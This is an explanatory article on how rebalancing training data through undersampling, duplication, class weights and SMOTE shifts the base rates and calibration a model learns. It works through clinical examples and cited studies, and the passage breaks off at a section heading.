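# How rebalancing training data changes the base rates and probabilities a model learns

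## Base rates, calibration and the reasons for rebalancing data

Rebalancing training data means changing the proportions of classes or sources in the data from which a statistical model learns. A hospital that wants to predict a rare disease may copy the records of its few sick patients many times, or discard most of the records of healthy ones. A company building a language model may give program code several times the share it has in the collected texts. Both want a model that performs better on something rare or valuable. But a model also learns from its data how common each outcome is, so if the proportions in the data no longer match those in the world, its probabilities can be systematically wrong.

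### One patient in a hundred

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 patients at a clinic have a certain disease. The *base rate*, or prior, is the share of all patients who have the disease, regardless of their features, which here is 1%. A doctor diagnosing a patient needs a *conditional probability*, the share of sick people among patients with the same features. Suppose a blood test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 9% of healthy ones. Then 90 sick patients and 891 healthy ones test positive, so the probability of disease given a positive result is 90/981, or about 9.2%. Most people guess far higher because they forget that the many healthy patients produce many false positives.

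The calculation is shorter in *odds*, which are p/(1−p) for a probability p. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times more often it occurs among the sick than among the healthy. For a positive test, it is 90% over 9%, or 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the likelihood ratio, so the odds after a positive test are 10 to 99, which is again a probability of 9.2%. With *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, the multiplication becomes addition. The patient's log-odds start at about −4.6, and the positive test adds about 2.3, bringing them to about −2.3.

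This scale is useful because the base rate and the evidence are separate terms. A clinic with a different base rate starts from a different number and adds the same 2.3, provided the test detects the same share of sick patients there and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. *From biomarker discovery to prediction models* (2026), on early tests for diabetes in pregnancy, gives an example in which 15% of women develop the condition. If a test is right for 80% of those who do and 80% of those who do not, a positive result is correct only about 41% of the time. The test's likelihood ratio is 4. For a condition with a base rate of 1%, a positive result from the same test would be correct about 4% of the time.

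### What cross-entropy loss aims at

A classifier takes in a patient's features and outputs a probability p of disease. Training adjusts the classifier to minimize a *loss*, usually cross-entropy, which is −ln p for each sick patient and −ln(1−p) for each healthy one. A confident wrong answer therefore produces a large loss.

Take the 981 patients who test positive, and suppose the model has nothing else to go on, so that it must assign them all the same p. If a fraction q of them are sick, the average loss is

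−q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. When q is 9.2%, the average loss per patient is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.43 for a prediction of 1%, and a minimum of 0.31 for a prediction of 9.2%. Statisticians call a loss *proper* when predicting the true probability minimises its average.

However, q in the formula is the share of sick patients in the training file, not in the clinic. Duplicating sick patients in the file raises q and therefore the best p, and a short formula gives the size of the increase in p. The same mismatch arises without anyone altering the data when a model moves between hospitals. As Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration*, an algorithm developed where a disease is common may systematically overestimate risk where it is rarer.

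The argument assumes that a model can assign any probability to any kind of patient, but real models cannot. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which even logistic regression, a standard method that makes the log-odds a weighted sum of the features, gets the probabilities wrong. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a single feature, and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so even its best fit does not match these steps.

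The main theorem of Błasiok and colleagues relates the error in a model's probabilities to how much a simple adjustment of its outputs could still lower the loss. If no such adjustment helps much, the probabilities are close to right. Large neural networks can build such adjustments into their layers, so long training on plenty of data should leave few that would still help. The researchers offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many recent image classifiers and language models produce fairly trustworthy probabilities without further treatment. For rebalancing, this means that a model that fits its training distribution better should also reproduce that distribution's base rate more closely, even if that rate is wrong.

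### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 20% turn out to be sick. The most direct check is a *reliability diagram*, which groups patients by predicted probability and plots the share of sick patients in each group against the group's average prediction. The points lie near the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model overestimates risk. For this plot, Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. At a base rate of 1%, finding 200 sick patients requires a sample of about 20,000.

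Two numbers summarise the most common calibration errors. Both come from fitting a small logistic regression to fresh data, with the model's own log-odds as the input. The *calibration intercept* is the amount to add to those log-odds to make the average prediction right. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. If a model puts the odds of disease ten times too high for every patient, its intercept is −ln 10, or about −2.3. The *calibration slope* is the factor by which to multiply the log-odds. It is ideally 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, patients with predicted risks of 1% and 99% have actual risks of about 9% and 91%.

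The model for blocked coronary arteries that Van Calster and colleagues use as a case study had both faults. Its developers fitted it to 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63. The condition was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, which by itself would have made the predictions too low. Other differences between the two groups of patients must have pushed the predictions up, so a bad intercept doesn't prove that the base rate is wrong.

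Machine-learning papers more often report the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each group of a reliability diagram, averaged over groups in proportion to their size. The result depends on the choice of groups, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) warns of instability and bias for that reason. The problem is worse for rare diseases. For example, a model might assign 0.1% to a random half of the clinic's patients and 1.9% to the other half. Both figures are wrong, since 1% of each half is sick. But if the groups are ten percentage points wide, all the patients fall into the lowest one, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 1%, so the ECE is zero.

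The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. Like cross-entropy, it is proper, and lower is better. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, splits the expected score into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which is the part that would remain if every probability were corrected. A better Brier score can therefore come from a reduction in either loss. The score's scale also depends on the base rate. In the clinic, a model that assigns everyone 1% gets nearly the same score as one that assigns everyone 0% (0.0099 and 0.0100).

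Computing the score on sick patients alone is a worse idea. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier study that did this and then concluded that discarding healthy cases had improved the probabilities. The lower score meant only that the predictions for sick patients had moved closer to 1.

### Perfect ranking with every probability wrong

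A different property, *discrimination*, is how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that assigns 60% to each of the clinic's 100 sick patients and 55% to each of the 9,900 healthy ones has an AUROC of 1, although none of its probabilities is right and its average prediction is 55 times the base rate. Conversely, a model that assigns 1% to everybody is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian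 tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but would lead to every woman being advised against advanced surgery.

Poor calibration can change who gets treated. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham are two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a validation on two million patients, they ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would have chosen NICE Framingham, the worse model for deciding whom to treat.

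### The accuracy argument

The usual reason for rebalancing is that accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, can be misleading when one class is rare. In the clinic, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses everyone who is ill. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recall a real example in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. On the mammography records that motivated SMOTE, the best-known method of making synthetic examples, a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the majority class scored 97.68%.

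A model with good probabilities has the same problem if its users label a patient sick only when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. With a base rate of 1%, a patient needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99 to exceed that cut-off. The blood test, with its ratio of 10, is never enough. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues with a 1% event rate, ordinary models with a cut-off of 0.5 had a median *sensitivity* (the share of sick patients they flag) of 0% and a median *specificity* (the share of healthy patients they don't flag) of 100%.

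Several remedies are in common use:

- Undersampling discards healthy patients at random, in the clinic's case until 100 remain beside the 100 sick ones.
- Random oversampling duplicates sick patients until there are as many of them as of healthy ones.
- Synthetic oversampling adds invented sick patients, which SMOTE makes by interpolating between real ones.
- Class weights multiply the loss on every sick patient, here by 99, and leave the records alone.
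- A moved threshold leaves both the data and the model alone and flags patients at a lower probability than 0.5.

Undersampling, duplication, synthetic examples and class weights all count as rebalancing because they change the class proportions that enter the loss. Moving the decision threshold leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This difference is central to the dispute over whether rare classes need special treatment at all. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that the problem comes from using accuracy as the measure and 0.5 as the default threshold, and given the arithmetic above, they seem right. The choice of threshold should depend on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Flagging patients at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each sick patient found, while flagging them at 50% means accepting only one. Few doctors would agree to a 50% threshold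 for cancer, and the clinicians consulted about ADNEX settled on thresholds between 5% and 40%.

Intharah and colleagues list several reasons besides a wrong threshold that rare classes are hard to predict, including overlap between the classes, noisy examples and a shortage of cases. A training set of 2,500 patients with a 1% base rate has about 25 sick patients, and no threshold makes up for having so few. Copying the same 25 doesn't seem to make up for it either, which is part of the appeal of synthetic examples. That appeal is wide, with more than 34,000 works citing the original SMOTE paper by November 2026, half of them from outside computer science.

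### Language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the *tokens*, words or pieces of words, that could come next in a text. It outputs a probability for each one; Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 152,000 tokens. *Pretraining* minimises cross-entropy on trillions of tokens of web pages, code, papers and books. *Midtraining* continues on a smaller and more specialised set of documents, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, typically with example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of scoring the prediction of existing text. At each stage the developers choose the *data mixture*, the shares of the different sources. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger,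 Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all three stages of an open model. For pretraining, its developers cut general web pages from 87% of the text they had collected to 76% of the text they trained on, and raised code from 1.5% to 6.9%, which meant repeating the code about three times. They chose the mixture largely by training many tiny models on different proportions and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks, so the shares reflect usefulness rather than how often things occur in the world. Most companies publish less. Anthropic (2026) lists the kinds of source behind its Claude models but describes them as a "proprietary mix" and doesn't give their shares, so outsiders have no figures for working out the base rates in the training data.

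## How changing class proportions changes predicted probabilities

A developer who rebalances patient records knows how many sick and healthy patients the records included before and after. With those four counts, the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how rebalancing changes every probability that a well-fitted model will learn.

### One multiplier for every patient

For a patient with features x, Bayes' rule in odds form is

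odds of disease given x = (number sick ÷ number healthy) × (share of the sick with x ÷ share of the healthy with x).

The first factor is the class odds, which are 1 to 99 in the clinic. The second is the likelihood ratio. Discarding or copying patients at random changes the size of a class but, apart from chance, not the mix of features within it. Every likelihood ratio therefore stays the same, and only the class odds change:

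new odds given x = old odds given x × (new class odds ÷ old class odds).

The multiplier does not depend on x, so it is the same for every patient. Balancing the clinic's classes raises the class odds from 1/99 to 1, so the multiplier is 99.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of the clinic's 981 patients with a positive blood test, 90 (9.2%) are sick. If the developer keeps all 100 sick patients and a random 100 of the healthy ones, the patients with a positive test will include the same 90 sick patients but only about 9 healthy ones. Now 90/99, or 90.9%, of the patients who test positive are sick, and the odds of being sick after a positive test have risen from 10/99 to 10.

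| True risk | True odds | Odds × 99 | Probability learned from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 1% | 1/99 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 11 | 91.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The error in percentage points is largest for patients with a true risk of about 9%, so it is close to its maximum for patients who test positive in the clinic.

Multiplying the odds by 99 adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to the log-odds. A logistic regression can produce this shift by changing only its intercept and keeping the same feature weights. On the clinic's real patients, such a model would have a calibration slope of 1 and a calibration intercept of −4.6.

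The multiplier is the new ratio of the two classes divided by the old ratio. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003) gives the example of a rare class whose ratio to the other class goes from 1:5 to 1:1, which makes the multiplier 5. Using the rare class's share of the total, which goes from one sixth to one half, would incorrectly give 3.

Using only the blood test, a model trained on the balanced data gives 90.9% to the 981 patients who test positive and 9.9% to the 9,019 who test negative, so its average prediction in the clinic is about 18%, not 50%. The average would be 50% if the test were worthless, and it would be correct if the test were perfect, because every patient would then get 0% or 100%. The same multiplier therefore distorts the average prediction less when the features separate the classes well.

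### Ranking and cut-offs

Multiplying all the odds by the same positive number keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC does not change. But more patients exceed any fixed cut-off. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a patient's odds in the balanced model exceed 1 when their original odds exceed 1/99, which is a probability of 1%. So a cut-off of 50% on the balanced model flags the same patients as a cut-off of 1% on the original model.

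Whatever the base rate, balancing the classes and then using a cut-off of 0.5 has the same effect as keeping the original class proportions and using the base rate as the cut-off. In the clinic, this means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each sick patient found. For a disease with a base rate of 0.1%, it would mean accepting up to 999, even if a missed case and a false alarm each did as much harm as before.

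Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general version of this result that takes the harms into account. Suppose a learning method always uses a cut-off of 0.5, but the costs of the two errors make t the right cut-off. Multiplying the number of common-class examples by t/(1−t) then produces the right decisions. Doctors who want to flag patients at 10% would keep 1/9 of the 9,900 healthy records, or 1,100, which is 11 for each sick patient.

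Elkan nevertheless advises against rebalancing with the standard methods of the time, and recommends training on the original data and applying the chosen cut-off to the resulting probabilities. One reason is that some classifiers estimate how features are distributed within each class, then combine these estimates with the base rate using Bayes' rule. Rebalancing changes only the estimated base rate in such a classifier, so there is little reason to expect it to improve decisions. Training on the original data also lets a developer change the cut-off later without retraining.

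### The earlier history in case-control studies

Epidemiologists worked with altered class proportions for decades before machine learning researchers took up the subject. To study a rare disease, they collect patients who have it (cases) and a similar number of people who don't (controls), because following a random sample of the population would yield few cases. The disease is then far more common in the study than in the population. In *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (2000), Breslow, Robins and Wellner credit Jerome Cornfield's 1951 work for the observation that this sampling leaves the odds ratio unchanged, which makes these studies usable. In the clinic, the odds of disease are 91 times as high after a positive test as after a negative one. The ratio is the same in the balanced data, because balancing multiplies both odds by the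 same factor.

J. A. Anderson showed in 1972 that researchers could fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data, as though they had sampled people without regard to disease, and still get the best estimates of the feature weights. Anderson's proof covered only discrete features, but Prentice and Pyke (1979) extended the result to features of any kind in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*. But as Breslow and colleagues note, researchers cannot estimate the intercept from case-control data alone, because the study design fixes the ratio of cases to controls. To calculate actual risks, researchers need a base rate from outside the study.

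Economists reached the same result separately. They usually credit a 1977 paper by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden, according to *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001). King and Zeng brought the method to political science, where the rare event was war. Their data covered pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations (0.34%) were at war. They argue that researchers could do without nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on their conclusions, provided they correct the intercept afterwards.

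King and Zeng also warn that logistic regression underestimates rare events in small samples. This is a weak reason to rebalance, because the bias is tiny compared with the shift that rebalancing causes. For the simplest case, they approximate the error in the intercept as (π − 0.5)/(nπ(1−π)), where π is the average predicted probability and n is the number of observations. With 2,500 patients and a base rate of 1%, the error is −0.02, which lowers the odds by about 2%, whereas balancing the classes multiplies the odds by 99. The bias can be larger in models with many features.

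### The assumption about each class

The derivation assumes that rebalancing doesn't change the distribution of examples within each class. The sick patients in the rebalanced data must be a fair sample of the original sick patients, and likewise for the healthy ones. Random selection within each class ensures this, apart from chance differences, but other kinds of selection may not. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have liver cancer. Besides having cancer, the patients had sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. A model fitted to these data would predict a higher probability of cancer for people with signs of good access to care, and no change to the intercept would correct that.

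A developer who discards mainly the healthy patients who look obviously healthy also breaks the assumption. The odds then rise by a factor that varies from patient to patient. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, deliberately keep mostly the examples whose outcomes are surprising given their features, since the others carry little information. They can undo the varying shift because they know how likely each example was to be kept. Synthetic examples made by interpolation are harder to correct for, since they add patients with new combinations of features.

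Selecting examples by their features alone has a different effect. If a hospital doubles the share of patients over 70 in its training data, whether or not they are sick, a larger share of the records may come from sick patients. But the risk at each age stays the same, so a model that includes age and is flexible enough should predict the same risk for each patient as before. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) illustrates the difference with a model that estimates the size of a tumour from a scan. Discarding noisy scans does not change the relation between scan and tumour size, but discarding patients who received little contrast agent does, because the dose affects the image and is not an input to the model. Whether the correct predictions change therefore depends on how the developer chose the examples, not just on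 the class totals.

### Why three methods have the same target

Undersampling, duplication and class weights all lead to the same odds in the clinic. Undersampling leaves 90 sick and about 9 healthy patients with a positive test. Copying each sick patient until there are 99 records of each gives 8,910 sick records and 891 healthy ones, which is the same ratio. With class weights, the average loss for patients with the same features, a fraction q of whom are sick, becomes

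−99 q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p).

The minimum is where p/(1−p) = 99 q/(1−q), so the predicted odds are again 99 times the true odds. *Prediction model for rare events in longitudinal follow-up and resampling methods* (2023) treats random resampling as a weighted logistic regression with random weights. A duplicated patient's weight is the number of copies, and an undersampled patient's weight is 0 or 1.

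Practitioners sometimes overlook that weighting a class in the loss has the same effect as oversampling it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a warning system for hospital patients with an event rate of 4.4%. Its developers rejected oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but they gave each event a weight of about 22 in the loss. That weight moves a true risk of 4.4% to about 50%, just as training on 22 copies of each event would.

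In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) formally relate the probabilities that a resampled model targets to the ones a doctor wants. The resampled model estimates risk in an artificial population in which the disease is common, and it may be perfectly calibrated for that population. Collecting more patients and resampling them in the same way would only bring its predictions closer to the risks in the artificial population, which are not the ones the doctor wants.

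### Where the methods differ in practice

The equivalence holds with unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. With limited data, the most obvious difference is that undersampling discards information, although the loss can be small. Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the precision of a logistic regression depends on the number of rare cases and hardly at all on the total number of records. Discarding most of the common class loses almost no precision as long as the remaining common cases still far outnumber the rare ones.

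In the blood test example, the variance of the estimated log odds ratio is roughly the sum of 1/n over the four groups of patients (sick or healthy, positive or negative). With all 9,900 healthy patients, the variance is 0.112. Keeping only 1,000 of them, ten for each sick patient, raises it by about a tenth to 0.123, and keeping only 100, which balances the classes, roughly doubles it to 0.233. King and Zeng suggest that researchers will seldom need more than two to five times as many common cases as rare ones.

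Duplication keeps every record but adds no information. Wang shows that it can make estimates less precise than those from the original data. This happens partly because random copying duplicates some patients more than others. Copies can also get around safeguards against overfitting. Some tree-based models require at least 20 records in each final group, and twenty copies of one patient meet that requirement. Giving the patient a weight of 20 instead usually avoids this problem because the software counts records, not weights.

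Many models are regularised with a penalty on large feature weights, which pulls predictions towards the average. If the software sums the loss over all records, the sum covers 200 records after undersampling and 19,800 after duplication. The same penalty setting will therefore shrink the feature weights more in the undersampled model, and the two models' predictions will differ by more than chance.

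### When the model is too simple

All three methods have problems when the model cannot fit the true pattern. Fithian and Hastie construct an example with a rare disease and two features, eating oatmeal and having a family history of the disease. Among the 10% of people with a family history, oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1. For everyone else, it lowers them from −5 to −10. A logistic regression without a term for the combination of the two features estimates a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. The estimated effect multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 on the original population but by 0.44 on balanced data, which makes oatmeal seem protective.

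The reversal occurs because logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near 0.5, and differences between very small probabilities have little effect on the fit. In the original population, only people with a family history have risks large enough to affect it much. Balancing raises everyone's log-odds, so the much larger group without a family history then has the most influence. This changes the feature weights and the ranking of patients, as well as the intercept.

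This may be the best theoretical argument for rebalancing a simple model. In the clinic's balanced data, the patients with probabilities near 0.5 are those with a true risk near 1%. If doctors make decisions at about that level of risk, a model that fits best there could be more useful to them. The argument is weaker for flexible models, which can fit well at every level of risk. Dockès and colleagues found a similar contrast when they predicted smoking among participants in the UK Biobank health study. The training and test groups differed in age, so the researchers gave more weight to training examples resembling the test group. This improved a linear model but worsened a flexible one, for which the weights only added noise.

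### Trees grown until their leaves are pure

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions into final groups called leaves, and uses the share of sick patients in each leaf as its predicted probability. A *random forest* averages the predictions of hundreds of trees. Developers often let these trees grow until every leaf contains only one class, so each tree predicts either 0 or 1. These predictions correspond to odds of zero or infinity, which stay the same when multiplied by 99. Class weights can therefore alter such a tree only by changing its questions, and Elkan shows that the usual rules for choosing questions are not very sensitive to class proportions.

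Duplication does little more, since the copies land in the same leaf as the original. It has some effect in a forest, where each tree trains on a random draw from the records and misses any given one about 37% of the time. A patient with 99 copies will almost never be missing. Undersampling, by contrast, removes healthy patients from the neighbourhood of sick ones, so a new patient is much more likely to land in a sick patient's leaf.

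The results in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) fit this reasoning. Liu trained random forests and another kind of tree ensemble on five datasets. The average expected calibration error was 0.052 on the original data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.064 with duplication and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most imbalanced dataset, with a base rate of 1.4%, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 records, because a random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing moves a risk of 1.4% to 50%, which alone could produce an error this large if the features carried little information.

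Even undersampled forests do not follow the odds formula exactly. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training records contained a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the records without fires, trained forests with pure leaves, and used the formula to reverse the resulting shift in probabilities. The predicted total number of fires varied with the share they kept and how they set up the trees, and the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest. The totals should have been about the same if the formula described the forests correctly.

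This may be partly because trees can get the base rate wrong even without rebalancing. In simulations by Phelps and colleagues, single trees trained on unaltered data predicted the right average when the classes were nearly equal, but overestimated it by 23% when the rare class made up 2% of the data. The direction of the error can also vary. When the researchers cut the wildfire model's features from 15 to 11, the relation between the share of records kept and the predicted number of fires appeared to reverse, and they could not explain why.

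## What synthetic minority examples add to the shift

Copying a sick patient's record adds no information about what other sick patients might look like. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) studied mammography records, where only 260 of 11,183 samples showed calcifications. Decision trees trained on many copies of the rare examples grew large and drew small, specific regions around them. The researchers proposed adding synthetic examples between the real rare ones. This changes the distribution of sick patients as well as their number, whereas the odds formula for duplication assumes the distribution stays the same.

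### The algorithm

SMOTE makes a synthetic patient in four steps:

1. Choose a sick patient from the training data.
2. Find this patient's five nearest neighbours among the other sick patients.
3. Pick one of the five at random.
4. Place a new patient at a random position on the straight line between the two, and label it sick.

If x is the first patient and x′ the neighbour, the new patient is

x + u(x′ − x),

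where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In the original paper's example, the first patient has the feature values (6, 4) and the neighbour has (4, 3), so the difference is (−2, −1). If u is 0.3, the new patient is at (5.4, 3.7).

Balancing the clinic's 100 sick and 9,900 healthy patients requires 9,800 synthetic sick patients, or 98 for each real one. About 20 of those 98 fall on each of the five lines from a real sick patient to its neighbours. Elreedy and Atiya (2019) plot such data in *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, and the new points lie along these lines, with empty space between the lines.

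### Two thirds of the variance

A synthetic patient is a weighted average of two real ones, (1−u)x + ux′, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. If the two patients were independent draws from the sick population, where a feature has variance σ², the new patient's variance for a given u would be [(1−u)² + u²]σ². Since (1−u)² and u² each average 1/3 as u ranges from 0 to 1, the synthetic patients would have the same mean as the sick population but two thirds of its variance. Blagus and Lusa (2013) derive this result in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*.

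In practice the two patients are neighbours, so they resemble each other. If their values on the feature have correlation ρ and the same variance, the synthetic variance is (2+ρ)/3 times the original, so a correlation of 0.7 preserves 90% of the variance. But when there are many features, all patients are about equally far apart, and a patient's nearest neighbour is hardly more similar to them than a random patient is. In simulations by Blagus and Lusa, the assumption that the two patients are independent held for data with many features and failed for data with few.

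Synthetic patients also tend to lie closer to their starting points when there are more real sick patients or fewer neighbours. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, prove that the typical distance between a synthetic patient and its starting point is proportional to (K/n)^(1/d), where K is the number of neighbours, n the number of real sick patients and d the number of features. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 cuts this distance to a tenth with two features, but only to 63% with ten.

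Elreedy and Atiya measured the loss of variance on credit card data, summed over all features. The total variance of the synthetic examples was 10.7% lower than that of the real ones with three features, and 27.5% lower with all 28. Using 500 original examples instead of 50 reduced the shortfall from 31.9% to 26.5%, while using 20 neighbours instead of one increased it from 25.3% to 29.8%. Using one neighbour is most faithful to the original data, but it produces near-copies of the original examples, so they suggest using four to six.

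Sakho and colleagues show that if K stays at 5 while n grows, the synthetic distribution converges to the real one, but each synthetic patient also converges to the real patient it was generated from. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) adds that convergence is faster with closer neighbours. So with enough data, SMOTE becomes a form of duplication, and only the base-rate shift remains. People usually use SMOTE because they have few minority examples, so they are often far from this limit.

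Letting the random step go past the neighbour can restore the variance. *Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism* multiplies the step by 3/2, so that u ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the average of (1−u)² + u² is exactly 1. However, a third of the synthetic patients then lie beyond the neighbour, and their distribution can still have the wrong shape even though its variance is right.

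Because synthetic examples vary less than real ones, a classifier that predicts from a patient's nearest neighbours can favour the minority class even when the features carry no information about the disease. On each feature, the average squared distance from a new patient to a real one is 2σ², but to a synthetic one it is 5/3 σ². With enough features, this difference outweighs the random variation in distances. In a simulation by Blagus and Lusa with 300 uninformative features, every new sample's nearest neighbour was synthetic, so the classifier would have assigned every sample to the minority class.

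### A shift that varies from patient to patient

The effect on predicted probabilities follows from counting patients, as it did for duplication. Let f(x) be the density of real sick patients with features x, g(x) the density of synthetic ones, and m the number of synthetic patients per real sick patient. Adding the synthetic patients raises the number of sick patients at x in proportion to f(x) + m g(x), so

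new odds given x = old odds given x × (1 + m g(x)/f(x)).

If g equals f, the multiplier is 1 + m for everyone, which is 99 in the clinic. Otherwise, the multiplier depends on x. In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) write the same relation in log-odds, as a constant plus a remainder. The remainder is zero everywhere only if the synthetic and real densities match.

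Suppose the clinic measures a marker x that is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 among the healthy and mean 2 among the sick. The true odds of disease are then e^(2x−2)/99. Suppose the 98 synthetic patients for each real sick patient follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2/3. With only one marker, neighbours would be closer together than this assumes, so the example shows the full narrowing that many features can cause. The ratio g/f is √1.5 × e^(−(x−2)²/4), which is largest at the sick patients' mean and falls on both sides.

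| Marker x | True risk | Odds multiplied by | Risk after dividing the new odds by 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 45 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 94 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 121 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 94 | 34.5% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 45 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 14 | 80.6% |

Dividing the odds by 99 would exactly undo the effect of duplication. With synthetic examples, it leaves the predicted risk too high for typical sick patients and about 15 percentage points too low for the most obviously sick. Dividing by another number would only move the error to other patients. Hassanat and colleagues found the same problem in real data with overlapping classes, where even the best constant correction usually left oversampled models worse calibrated than models trained on the original data.

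A logistic regression cannot reproduce a multiplier that rises and falls, because its log-odds must be a straight line in x. In the balanced data, the two groups overlap most around x = 1, where the log-odds rise by about 2.5 per unit of x instead of the true 2. The fitted line will probably be too steep, which makes the predictions too extreme. A fitted slope of about 2.5 would give a calibration slope of about 2/2.5, or 0.8.

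The patients stay in the right order in this example, so recalibration with a curve fitted to fresh data could correct the probabilities. With several features, this may not work. Two patients can have the same true risk but lie at different distances from the centre of the sick group, and so get different multipliers. This changes the ranking, and recalibration cannot restore it because it gives patients with the same score the same probability.

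### Where the classes meet

SMOTE places new patients only between existing ones. Sakho and colleagues prove that the synthetic density falls to zero at the edge of the minority class's region, even if the real density does not. There, g/f is close to zero and the multiplier is close to 1, so the model learns nearly the original odds, while the odds elsewhere rise about a hundredfold. With five neighbours and many examples, the affected strip is very thin. Using more neighbours makes the synthetic patients more varied but widens the strip. Several variants of SMOTE, such as Borderline SMOTE, therefore create more examples near the healthy patients.

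The opposite error occurs when the sick patients form separate clusters or a curved band, because a line between two of them can then cross a region where almost everyone is healthy. SMOTE ignores healthy patients when it chooses neighbours, so it can place synthetic sick patients in that region. The real density f is tiny there, so the multiplier can be far above 99. Chawla and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the Adult census data, which gave one of their few unfavourable results. Some features varied widely within the minority class, and AUROC fell as they added more synthetic examples.

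A common way to check synthetic sick patients is to see whether the nearest real patient is sick. Hassanat and colleagues point out that this patient is often one of the two that SMOTE interpolated between, so the check is far too lenient. They instead generated synthetic patients from half of the data and compared them with the other half. On a diabetes dataset, 30 of 91 oversampling methods passed the usual check and none passed the stricter one. But real sick patients fail the stricter check at about the same rate as the best synthetic ones, because where the classes overlap, a sick patient's neighbours are mostly healthy. Failing it is weak evidence that a synthetic patient is unrealistic. Calibration depends mainly on whether the density of synthetic sick patients matches that of real ones.

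Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2024) made that comparison easier by deriving an exact formula for the density of SMOTE's output, which they confirmed by simulation. But the formula requires the real density, which a developer with data on 25 sick patients doesn't know.

### Categories and impossible combinations

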